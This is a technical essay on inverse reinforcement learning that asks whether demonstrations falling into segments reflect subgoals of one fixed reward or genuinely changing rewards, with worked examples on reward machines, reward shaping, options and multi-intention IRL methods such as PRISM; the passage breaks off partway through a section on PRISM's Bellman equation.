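# Subgoals of one fixed reward or genuinely different rewards: how to interpret demonstrations that fall into segments

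## What are the two explanations of a demonstration that falls into segments?

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a numerical score to states and actions, and researchers usually assume that the agent tries to maximise its total score. A demonstration is a record of the agent's behaviour as a sequence of states and actions. Engineers use IRL to teach robots from human examples, and neuroscientists use it to describe what drives an animal. In the classical methods, one reward function explains everything the demonstrator does. But many demonstrations fall into segments, stretches that a single simple goal explains well, with a visible change of behaviour between one segment and the next.

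*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with such a case, in which a woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically on the way to her destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. The last two explanations both fit what the onlooker saw, but an errand means that one objective lay behind both directions of travel, while a change of mind means that her objective may have changed when she turned back.

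### Reward, value and inference

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters.

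The woman is on a street of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. She starts at square 2. Her home is at square 4, and a café and a mailbox are both at square 0. At each step she can go left or right. Suppose she receives a reward of 10 for arriving home, where the walk ends, and nothing for any other step, and that each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth (a discount factor of 0.9).

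A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function gives, for each state, the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state on if it acts as well as possible. On this street it is 10 at square 3, one step from home, then 9 at square 2, 8.1 at square 1 and 7.29 at square 0. Actions also have values. From square 2, a step right is worth 9 and a step left is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, because she would have to walk back.

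A perfect planner would always go right. Real demonstrators slip, so much of the IRL literature uses a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q(s,a')\}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that behaviour is fully random at $\beta = 0$ and becomes optimal as $\beta$ grows without limit. The woman steps right from square 2 about 85% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% with $\beta = 3$.

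IRL reverses this calculation. Suppose an observer sees her take two steps left, from 2 to 1 to 0, and considers two candidate rewards, either 10 at home or 10 at the left end of the street. With $\beta = 1$, the home reward gives those two steps probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.18, and the left-end reward gives them 0.85 and 0.87. If the observer thought the candidates equally likely beforehand, the odds after seeing the steps are about 27 to 1 in favour of the left end.

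Considering only two candidates makes the problem look easier than it is, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which set out the problem formally, characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the problem as ill-posed for the same reason, even when the observer knows the demonstrator's policy completely. On the five-square street, for example, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

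### One ranking of histories, or two

If the woman now turns at square 0 and walks right all the way home, the two legs of her walk form two segments, and neither "home" nor "the left end" explains both well.

One explanation is that a single, richer reward function stays fixed throughout. Suppose she gets a reward of 10 for posting a letter and 10 for arriving home. From square 2, posting the letter first and then walking home is worth about 14.9 (9 for the letter and 5.9 for the later arrival), while going straight home is worth 9. So she goes left, posts the letter and then walks home, and the same reward function applies at every step. The state now has to include whether she still has the letter, because the best direction from a square can depend on it.

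In this account, her ranking of complete histories, each covering everything that happens from start to finish, stays constant. When she set out, she ranked posting the letter and then going home above going home with the letter unposted, and she still does when she reaches her door. Her behaviour changed at the mailbox because her situation had changed. She had posted the letter, and only the walk home was left.

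The rival explanation involves no letter. She set out for the café, but at the door she no longer wanted to go in. At square 2 she would have ranked an hour in the café above an hour at home. At square 0 she ranks the hour at home higher, although she has learned nothing new and the café, the street and her own condition have not changed. This is a reward change, which means that an agent ranks the same complete futures differently while its beliefs and circumstances stay the same. In symbols, there are two futures $f$ and $g$, open from the same state, such that $f$ has the higher discounted sum under the earlier reward function and $g$ has the higher discounted sum under the later one.

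The words "from the same state" matter because a future that begins with a letter in her pocket differs from one that begins without it. Once she has posted the letter, a second walk to the mailbox is worth nothing to her, but that doesn't show that she has stopped caring about the post. A fair comparison requires putting the letter back in her pocket. If she would then post it again, her reward has not changed.

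Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize changing rewards in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use a family of reward functions, indexed by the person's "cognitive state", and allow two functions in the family to score the same transition differently. Their notion of change is deliberately broad. A cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so a change of opinion about the facts can count. Doubling every reward would also count, because it changes the scores, even though it doesn't change any ranking. The definition by rankings is narrower in both respects, as it needs to be if the question is whether the demonstrator came to want something else.

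A modeller can turn any changing reward into a fixed one by adding a variable to the state for what the person currently wants. In the woman's case, a single function would then reward reaching the café when the variable is "café" and reaching home when it is "home". Carroll and colleagues consider this move in an appendix and reject it as a solution to their own problem, because it leaves open which of a person's evaluations should count when they conflict. It also doesn't help to interpret a demonstration, because if every reward change can be described this way, calling the reward fixed tells us nothing. The description is informative only when the added variables record facts about the world or the body, such as whether the letter is in the box or how long ago the agent drank.

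### Means and parts

Under the fixed-reward explanation, each segment of the demonstration has a subgoal. A subgoal is a state that the agent pursues in that segment because the state contributes to a larger objective, which it can do in two ways.

It can be a means, as when someone grasps a cup in order to carry it to the table. The only reward is for the cup being on the table, so grasping it earns nothing. Grasping still has a high value, in the technical sense above, because it leads to a state from which the reward is close. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about preferences between goods. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, and without a further purpose she would not have the preference.

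A segment can also be one part of a composite task, such as posting the letter and getting home, where each part contributes its own reward. If a friend offers the woman a bed for the night, she no longer needs to go home, but she still wants the letter posted. Grasping the cup is different because it is only a step toward getting the cup to the table. If someone else carries the cup there, there is no reason to grasp it.

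The two cases differ in what the state has to contain. The agent can usually see whether the hand holds the cup, and therefore which step comes next. With errands, the scene may not show this. The woman stands on the same square before and after posting the letter, so the state must include a record of her progress to distinguish the two moments. An observer whose model omits that record will see her go left from the square on one occasion and right on another, and may wrongly conclude that she wants different things.

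### Visible shifts that are not reward changes

A subgoal is only one of the things that can produce a turn without any change of reward.

Noise is always a possible explanation. If the woman only wanted to get home, her two steps left were mistakes, with a joint probability of about 3% at $\beta = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that probability to 21%. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a low $\beta$ fits nearly every path moderately well and none closely.

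New information is harder to tell apart from a reward change, because everyday speech uses the same words for both. Suppose the woman reached the café and found a notice saying it was closed on Mondays. We might say she "changed her mind about where she was going", but only her information has changed, and she still prefers an hour in an open café to an hour at home. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, a paper in decision theory, separates these sources of preference change. In its first model, preferences shift only because the agent's information shifts, while fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. Another model also lets prior beliefs shift. Only the most general model allows fundamental desires to change, and only that kind of change is a reward change.

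Learning can also produce segments, but more slowly. A newcomer to a town wanders through side streets in her first week and walks straight home in her second. The record has an exploring segment and a homing segment because she learned the way, though she wanted to get home throughout.

The surroundings can also bend the walker's path, as when roadworks close the pavement or a wall stands between her and her door. Bodily condition is arguably a circumstance too. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want an assistant to serve it again. They find it reasonable that beliefs, satiation and similar factors should generally not count as changes of reward, but they call the satiation case debatable and leave their formalism neutral. Treating hunger as a circumstance is more useful, because the person still prefers breakfast when hungry to no breakfast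 when hungry, and that preference will apply again tomorrow morning.

A model that leaves out one of these causes will attribute its effects to something else. Baker and colleagues tested readings of this sort in experiments with human observers, and their models don't represent the agent's beliefs separately because they assume it knows its environment completely. Such a model can't represent what the agent learned from the notice on the café door, so it must explain the resulting turn as noise, a changed goal or a subgoal.

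### Why the two explanations run together

A segmentation marks the points where one simple description of the behaviour stops fitting and another starts to fit. Such a point can appear because the demonstrator moved to a new subgoal of the same reward or because the reward changed, and we can't tell which from the segmentation alone.

The word "goal" adds to the confusion because it can mean either what an agent is heading for at the moment or what it wants in the end. When the woman posts her letter, her goal changes in the first sense but not in the second. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, write that demonstrations from any goal-directed agent contain "latent goal switches". Their examples include a mouse that alternates between seeking water and returning home, and a person remotely controlling a robot arm to reach, grasp and place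 within one demonstration. Their method fits a separate reward function to each such "intention". From recordings of robot manipulation, it recovered four recognisable phases, which they label approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle.

Those phases are real features of the recordings, but they are poor evidence that the operator's objective changed. The operator closes the gripper to lift the object, and would presumably name the same destination for it whenever asked. Grasping is a means to that end, so a separate reward function for it describes a step of the plan.

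*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) covers both explanations. The title uses the word "subgoal", and the abstract adds that the method handles cases where the agent's intentions "change over time". The paper divides demonstrations in order to describe them more compactly. A single global reward could describe an agent that visits several intermediate targets before heading for a final one, but it would need many redundant entries, while a handful of local goals would be enough. That is a good reason to use the notation, but it leaves open whether the agent had one objective or several in succession. In the basic form of the model, each subgoal is itself a small reward function, with a positive constant at one state and zero everywhere else, so a modeller who believed that the agent's desires had changed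 at each boundary could write down the same thing.

Foresight does not separate the two explanations either, because an agent with one fixed objective may fail to plan ahead and an agent whose objective changes may still do so. A tourist with a fixed list of sights may walk to whichever is nearest without considering the one after it. Her behaviour has segments and her objective is constant, but she does not plan across the boundaries, that is, choose her actions in one segment with regard to what later segments will require or reward. A law student who expects to lose interest in law after graduating may choose courses that will be useful in another career. She plans across the boundary even though her reward changes. Whether behaviour has segments, whether the demonstrator planned across them and whether the objective changed are therefore three separate questions.

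## How does one fixed reward produce behaviour in segments?

An agent with a fixed reward function can spend part of a demonstration pursuing something that gives no reward. This follows from the dynamic programming principle, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle lets us divide a plan into segments and work out what each is for.

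### What the end of a segment is worth

Suppose a segment ends when the agent first reaches one of a set of exit states, and that this takes $T$ actions. With $r$ for the reward function, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $V^*$ for the value of a state under the best possible behaviour, the principle gives

$$V^*(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^T\, V^*(s_T)\right]$$

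The sum covers the rewards inside the segment, and the last term accounts for all later rewards through the value of the exit state, discounted by the time it takes to get there. So the agent's behaviour inside the segment also solves a smaller problem, which stops at the exit and gives a final reward of $V^*(s_T)$, the segment's exit value. If another way of acting did better in the smaller problem, the agent could act that way until the exit, continue optimally from there and beat the optimal plan, which is impossible.

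*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013) uses the same fact to break up large planning problems. The planner divides the states into regions, estimates the value of each state through which the agent can leave a region, and solves each region separately. If the estimates are exact, the local solutions are optimal.

For example, an agent might receive a reward of 10 for opening a door while holding a key, and no reward for anything else. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent opens the door on the fifth action after taking the key, the state just after taking the key has a value of 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, even though the key itself carries no reward. A reward on the key would fully explain the agent's direct walk to it, and a reward on the door would explain the second segment equally well. To an observer who fits each segment separately, the agent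 therefore seems to have two goals.

Moving the door shows that the key's value depends on the reward for opening it. If the agent can't open the door until the tenth action after taking the key, the value of holding the key falls from 6.56 to 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87. A reward for the key itself would not change with the distance to the door. Suppose a coin worth 5 lies beside the key and the agent can pick up only one of them. Taking the key is worth 0.9 × 6.56, or 5.90, when the door is near and 3.49 when it is far away, so the agent takes the key when the door is near and the coin when it is far. An agent that received a reward of 5.90 for taking the key itself would take the key in both cases.

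The key is only a means to an end, so all of its value is exit value. Posting the letter, by contrast, earns the woman 10 in addition to the exit value of 7.29 for being four steps from home.

Dietterich works through a similar calculation for a simulated taxi in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. The taxi drives on a grid of 25 squares, loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. In one starting position it needs two actions to fetch the passenger and eight more to deliver her, so the position is worth 20 − 10, or 10. Dietterich splits this into −2 for fetching her and 12 for delivering her (20 − 8). Fetching the passenger only loses points, so it is worthwhile only because it leads to the delivery.

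The taxi example also shows that a segment may reveal little about what comes after it. Dietterich notes that the passenger's destination doesn't affect how to fetch her, because fetching can end in only one way, with her in the taxi at the place where she was waiting. A driver who has planned the whole trip would make the same moves as one who hasn't yet thought about the destination. Later rewards can change the route within a segment only if the segment can end in more than one way, or at more than one time, and the endings differ in value.

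### First A, then B

The key-and-door reward is easy to write down because the state includes whether the agent holds the key. If the state has no such record, as with the woman's letter, a fixed reward may be unable to express the task.

If A is at the left end of her five-square street, B is at the right end, and she must start at square 2 and visit A and then B, she leaves square 2 going left and later crosses it going right. When the reward depends only on her location and there is no deadline, stepping left from square 2 has the same value both times, and so does stepping right. Both moves can be optimal only if these two values are equal, and then the reward doesn't favour either direction. So a reward that depends only on location can't express "first A, then B" in a way that explains her walk.

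If the state also records whether she has visited A, the difficulty disappears. With a reward of 10 for reaching B after visiting A, she goes left from square 2 before the visit and right afterwards.

In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) apply this remedy to robot learning. They look for points where the motion changes character consistently across demonstrations and treat these as subgoals. Placing a reward at the end of each segment can fail, they explain, because nothing then enforces the order. So they add a yes-or-no entry to the state for each subgoal, recording whether the robot has reached it, and run ordinary IRL on the enlarged state. They assume that one true reward underlies the local rewards, and that it is 1 if the robot reaches all the subgoals in sequence. In simulated parallel parking, a learner using their rewards reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer time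 steps than one using rewards from a standard IRL method without segments.

Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use parking as an example, but they ask a human expert to name the subgoals. A subgoal is a state that the agent must visit to complete the entire task, such as the place where the car has to turn before it can enter the space. The expert then demonstrates only the segments where the learner fails. The segments clearly serve one objective, because the expert chose their boundaries with the whole task in mind.

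### Reward machines

A reward machine is a general way to write down rewards that depend on progress. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, which I will call stages, with one rule for moving between them and another for assigning rewards. A labelling function identifies which relevant events have just happened in the environment, such as "the agent has picked up coffee". The current stage and these events determine the next stage and the reward.

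Their running example is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. The machine has two stages:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

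Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. In the first stage the robot heads for the coffee and ignores the office, and in the second it does the reverse.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduce reward machines by saying that the agent gets different reward functions at different times. They then show that a reward machine is equivalent to a single reward function over pairs of environment state and stage. Both descriptions are correct, which is one reason papers on segmented behaviour are easy to misread. The single-function description is informative here because a fixed rule determines the stage from recorded events.

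A machine with one stage can express any ordinary reward on states and actions. More stages allow sequences, loops and conditions, but a finite machine can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a room.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from behaviour. Their observer knows how the agent acts at each location after each possible history of events, up to some length, but can't see the rewards or the stages. If the agent acts differently at the same location after two histories, those histories must have led to different stages. The method collects all such pairs and searches for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different stages. A standard IRL step then recovers the rewards.

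In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares. Histories of length six were enough to recover the correct machine, though its stages might be named differently. The length that guarantees success is the number of locations times the square of the maximum number of stages allowed, or 256 for 16 squares and four stages.

Behaviour reveals an agent's task memory only where that memory affects what the agent does. In another test, a robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then another, while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it receives 0.2 and then nothing. In both final stages the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer can't tell from its behaviour which stage it is in. With up to four stages allowed,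 more than 1,000 machines fitted the data.

The follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), no longer assumes that the observer is told which events matter. In a small simulated warehouse, its method learned from the sequence of locations alone that one square was a pick-up point, another a drop-off point and four more a danger zone, again up to the choice of names. The method still needs the agent's exact policy after each history, whereas a real observer would have a limited number of demonstrations. Both papers also assume that one machine governs the whole record. If a demonstrator lost interest in coffee whenever she saw the café door, the method would represent that change as one more stage of the task.

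Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may need memory. The task may depend on progress, as with the coffee, or the agent may not see everything relevant about the present. Krishnan and colleagues' example of the second is a car that can't observe its own velocity. Pulling up and backing in require different actions at similar positions, so the best policy seems to depend on time, although the task stays the same.

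### Bonuses for progress

A learner that earns nothing until the door opens may take a long time to discover that the key is useful, so engineers often add a bonus for picking it up. This looks like a new goal, but it need not change what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when such a bonus is harmless. Their answer uses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

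$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Along any path, the $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ added at one step cancels the $\Phi(s')$ subtracted at the next, after discounting. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every plan that starts in $s_0$, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

In the key-and-door example, let the potential be 5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the door opens. Picking up the key earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The agent then loses 0.5 on each further step with the key and 5 on opening the door, which still brings its reward of 10. Discounted to the pick-up, these losses total exactly 4.5. If the agent instead drops the key on the next action, it loses 5, which also discounts to 4.5.

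If the agent instead received a plain bonus of 4.5 for every pick-up, and could drop the key and take it again, it could earn the bonus on every second action, for a total worth about 23.7. Taking the key once and opening the door would bring only 10.4, so the agent would never open the door. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any such addition to the reward may make the agent's best policy worse under the original reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

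The result means that a reward function that gives a bonus for the key can produce the same behaviour as one that rewards only the door. This also holds for noisy demonstrators who follow a Boltzmann policy, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the policy depends only on the differences between those values. A peak at the key in a fitted reward therefore doesn't prove that the demonstrator cared about the key itself.

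If the shaping potential equals the optimal value function, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that looks only one step ahead then chooses as well as one that plans all the way to the door.

### Supplies that run out, and deadlines

Behaviour can also turn without any subgoal, because the same reward function recommends different things as a supply shrinks or time runs short.

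A berry picker receives a constant reward of 1 per berry. A fresh bush yields eight berries in the first minute, six in the second, four in the third and two in the fourth, and another fresh bush is always a minute's walk away. If she stays at each bush for one minute, she averages 4 berries a minute, including the walk. Staying two minutes gives her 4.67, three gives 4.5 and four gives 4. If she hardly discounts the future, she should leave after two minutes, with six berries still on the bush. Her behaviour therefore falls into segments of walking to a bush, picking from it and leaving, although each berry is worth the same to her throughout. To explain this with one fixed reward, the state has to include how many berries are left on the bush. Thirst works similarly, but the quantity that changes is inside the body.

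A deadline makes the time remaining part of the state. Suppose a worker earns 1 for each coin she picks up and 10 for reaching an exit five steps away by her twentieth action, where each step or pickup takes one action. After ten actions, she should pick up a coin at her feet. If she is in the same place after fifteen, she should leave an identical coin, because picking it up would make her too late to earn the 10. An observer who didn't track the time might conclude that she had stopped wanting coins.

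In both cases the turn comes at a predictable point. If the bush had started with twice as many berries, or the deadline had been ten actions later, the turn would have come at a different point under the same reward function.

### Agents that plan in parts

So far the agent has planned its whole course at once. People and robots often use ready-made routines instead, such as "get the coffee" or "leave the room". In reinforcement learning, the usual formal version of such a routine is an option, which consists of a set of states where the routine can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. When one option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next.

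Two agents in the same place may act differently if they are carrying out different routines. In Dietterich's model, an agent's actions depend on both the state of the world and a stack, which is a list of the routines currently under way. The stack is another kind of memory, and an observer normally can't see it.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality for a task divided into routines. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the given routines allow. A recursively optimal policy meets the weaker condition that each routine is the best solution to its own subtask, given the routines it calls, without regard to the rest of the task.

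His example is a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one, with a reward of −1 per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The routine for leaving the left room treats both doors as equally good, so the robot takes the nearer one. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower, so from some squares the nearer door leads to a longer journey. If the programmer gives the doors their true exit values, −2 and −6, the locally best routine is also best for the whole task.

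The same gap appears in the key-and-door example if there are two keys. The agent needs two actions to reach the first key and ten more to open the door, or four actions to reach the second key and five more to open the door. The keys' exit values are 3.87 and 6.56. Discounted back to the start, these values are 3.14 and 4.30, so an agent that plans across the boundary chooses the second key. A recursively optimal agent that gets the same bonus for either key takes the nearer one. Toro Icarte and colleagues report this behaviour in their hierarchical method, which learns a separate option for each move between stages. Its coffee-fetching option takes the agent to the closest coffee station even when using another would make the whole delivery shorter.

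Agents have good reason to use routines that ignore their context. As Dietterich explains, such a routine can serve in many tasks, while one tuned to a single goal has to be worked out again for the next. So an early segment that shows no sign of later rewards is weak evidence of a reward change, because the demonstrator may be planning one subgoal at a time, like the tourist who always walks to the nearest sight.

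Routines can even make an agent with a fixed reward look as if its goal keeps changing. Dietterich considers a variant in which the robot can also move west and the routine for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot would move back and forth between the two rooms forever. The reward would still be −1 per move, and the programmer could stop the loop by letting the right-hand room's routine succeed only at the goal.

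## What do models with several rewards assume?

Reward machines and routines use one reward function and some form of memory to explain segments. A larger family of methods fits several reward functions to the data, along with a rule for dividing the data among them. These methods differ in what they attach a reward to.

Some models assign one reward to each trajectory, meaning a whole recording. As Šošić and colleagues describe it, the method of Babes and colleagues (2011) groups trajectories by the reward function that seems to explain them. Given recordings of ten drivers, six in a hurry and four saving fuel, it should find two groups. Because it assumes that each driver's reward stayed the same throughout, it can't represent a change of reward within a recording.

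Other methods attach rewards to parts of a trajectory. Michini and How call such a reward a subgoal, and Ranchod and colleagues (2015) call it a skill. In several later models, a hidden label called the mode records which reward function governs each step. Calling a reward a skill suggests something the demonstrator can do, while calling it an intention suggests something she wants. Mathematically, though, subgoals, skills and intentions are all reward functions that apply to only some steps.

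### Grouping the steps of one demonstration

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How try to avoid the long search for a single reward function complicated enough to explain a complicated demonstration. They instead sort the steps of the demonstration into groups and explain each group by a reward at a single state, its subgoal. Their model combines a prior over groupings with a likelihood for the observed actions, and a sampling procedure searches for groupings that score well on both.

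The prior is a Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who enter a restaurant one by one and choose a table. Here the customers are steps and the tables are groups. When step $i$ arrives and group $j$ already has $n_j$ members, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{join group } j) = \frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}$$

For example, suppose $\eta = 1$ and the first four steps form a group of three and a group of one. The fifth step joins the larger group with probability 3/5, joins the smaller with probability 1/5 and starts a new group with probability 1/5. Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a small $\eta$ keeps the number of groups low. The researcher doesn't have to fix that number in advance.

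The likelihood is the Boltzmann policy from the first section. It gives the probability of each action if the demonstrator was heading for the subgoal of that step's group.

There are too many possible groupings to check them all, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The sampler starts with every step in one group. In each round, it redraws each group's subgoal, favouring states that explain the group's steps well, and then reassigns each step. The chance that a step joins an existing group is proportional to the number of other steps in the group, multiplied by the probability of the step's action under the group's subgoal. Over many rounds, the sampler visits groupings in proportion to their posterior probability.

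In the street example, the woman takes two steps left and then four steps right to her door. Suppose the sampler is reassigning her first step, and there are two groups, one with its subgoal at the left end and the other with its subgoal at home. The left-end group contains one other step and gives the action a probability of 0.847. The home group contains four steps and gives it a probability of 0.153. Each group's weight is its number of other steps times this probability, so the weights are 0.847 and 0.61. If we ignore the option of a new group, the step joins the left-end group about 58% of the time.

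Her second step also went left, but the calculation doesn't use the fact that it came straight after the first. Shuffling the six steps would give the same result. Michini and How count this as an advantage, because the method can handle a demonstrator who ends where she began. Šošić and colleagues see it as a weakness. The model treats a single stray step the same way as the first step of a long walk in a new direction, so it cannot easily distinguish a slip from a real change of intention.

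Michini and How tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with walls. In one test, the demonstrator went round a loop of four subgoals and returned to the start. The method found all four, while three IRL methods that fit a single reward to locations failed to settle on a good answer. But they acknowledge that a single reward could also have explained the loop if it had included "temporal elements". Those elements would record progress, as the coffee robot's reward machine does. The test therefore rules out a fixed reward only if it has no memory.

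In another test, the data came from a single fixed reward, a weighted sum of distances to six landmarks. The subgoal method matched the demonstrator's choices about as well as the methods that assume one reward. Šošić and colleagues report a similar result for their extension of the model, which outperformed its rivals even when the true reward was spread over many states and the subgoal assumption was false. A good fit with several subgoals therefore doesn't show that several rewards produced the behaviour.

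Šošić and colleagues don't need that conclusion either, because their premise that behaviour can be "explained more efficiently locally" concerns only the length of the description. They do distinguish an agent with a fixed objective from one whose intentions change, and they point out that Michini and How's model doesn't separate the two. In their own framework, the version for a fixed objective assigns a subgoal to each state, so the agent has no reason to act differently when it returns to a state. The version for changing intentions lets the subgoal depend on time.

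This is an improvement, but it separates the two cases only if the state is complete. If the state leaves out the woman's letter, only the version for changing intentions fits her walk, because she crosses square 1 in both directions. That fit would show that something is missing from the state, which could be a changed desire or just the letter.

### Rewards that change over time

A demonstrator who is heading for the café now will probably still be heading there one step later. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) note in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that grouping models without this persistence often create redundant groups and jump rapidly between them. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that the mode follows a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one. A mode with a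 95% chance of continuing at each step lasts 20 steps on average.

Such a chain doesn't depend on the demonstrator's location. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* with a model called SWIRL, in which the probability of the next mode depends on the animal's location as well as its present mode. They suggest that a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water is likely to look for something else, while one that has been away for some time may be thirsty again. Each mode's reward can also depend on the last few states, which gives the model a short record of progress. The record can't be long because the number of combined states grows rapidly with its length. Sheng and colleagues calculate that remembering just two locations in a maze with 127 locations requires 16,129 combined states.

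Dynamic IRL assumes that the reward changes gradually instead of switching. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow write the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. One map might reward the water spout and another the nest. The weights drift in small random steps to represent slow influences such as thirst and fatigue. Setting the reward separately for each of 25 squares at each of 50 moments would take 1,250 numbers, but two goal maps and their weights take only 150. Using fewer numbers makes the model practical to fit, but it assumes that a few maps are enough.

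Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, returns to discrete modes and lets switching depend on a longer history. It assumes that each action comes from a Boltzmann policy for one of $K$ reward functions. A recurrent neural network updates a running summary as it processes the sequence and gives the probability of each mode at every step. Unlike a Markov chain over the modes, this summary can represent an influence that builds up, such as frustration after repeated failures.

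The fitting procedure alternates between guessing the modes and improving the model. It begins with provisional rewards and a provisional network. For each step, it combines the network's weight for a mode with the probability of the observed action under that mode's policy:

$$P(z_t = k \mid \text{data}) = \frac{f_{t,k}\;\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_{t,j}\;\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the mode at step $t$, $f_{t,k}$ is the network's weight for mode $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy for that mode's reward. Suppose the network gives the woman a 70% chance of being in a "café" mode and a 30% chance of being in a "home" mode, and she steps right from square 1. The café policy gives that step a probability of 13%, and the home policy gives it 82%. The update raises the probability of the home mode from 30% to about 73%.

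PRISM then retrains the network to predict these updated probabilities, with optional penalties for switching too often. It also refits each reward function, weighting each step by the probability that it belongs to that reward's mode. PRISM repeats the procedure until the results settle.

The reward fit relies on the fact that, under a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$, the difference between the values of two actions equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If an agent goes left 85% of the time and right 15%, left must be worth ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, more than right. Given the transition probabilities and the discount factor, these differences yield a set of linear equations for the reward that a computer can solve directly.

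Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose rewards they knew. The agent moves on a grid of 25 squares and either heads for the far corner or gives up and returns to the start. A hidden counter rises by one each time the agent meets a barrier, and the probability of switching is 0.15 times the count, up to 0.9. PRISM predicted new trajectories better than the alternatives, and its mode probabilities followed the hidden counter.

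PRISM's advantage was less clear in the rewards it recovered. For the "give up" reward, its average error was 5.60, against 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both rewards, but in their table a method with only one reward has a lower error for the "reach the corner" reward, 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40.

### Each mode as if it would last for ever

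Sheng and colleagues prove that their fitting problem splits exactly into one problem for the network and a separate one for each reward. This makes the computation easy, but the separation depends on what the model assumes about the demonstrator's foresight. The assumption is visible in the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards. For mode $k$, PRISM uses

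$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_k(s')\right]$$

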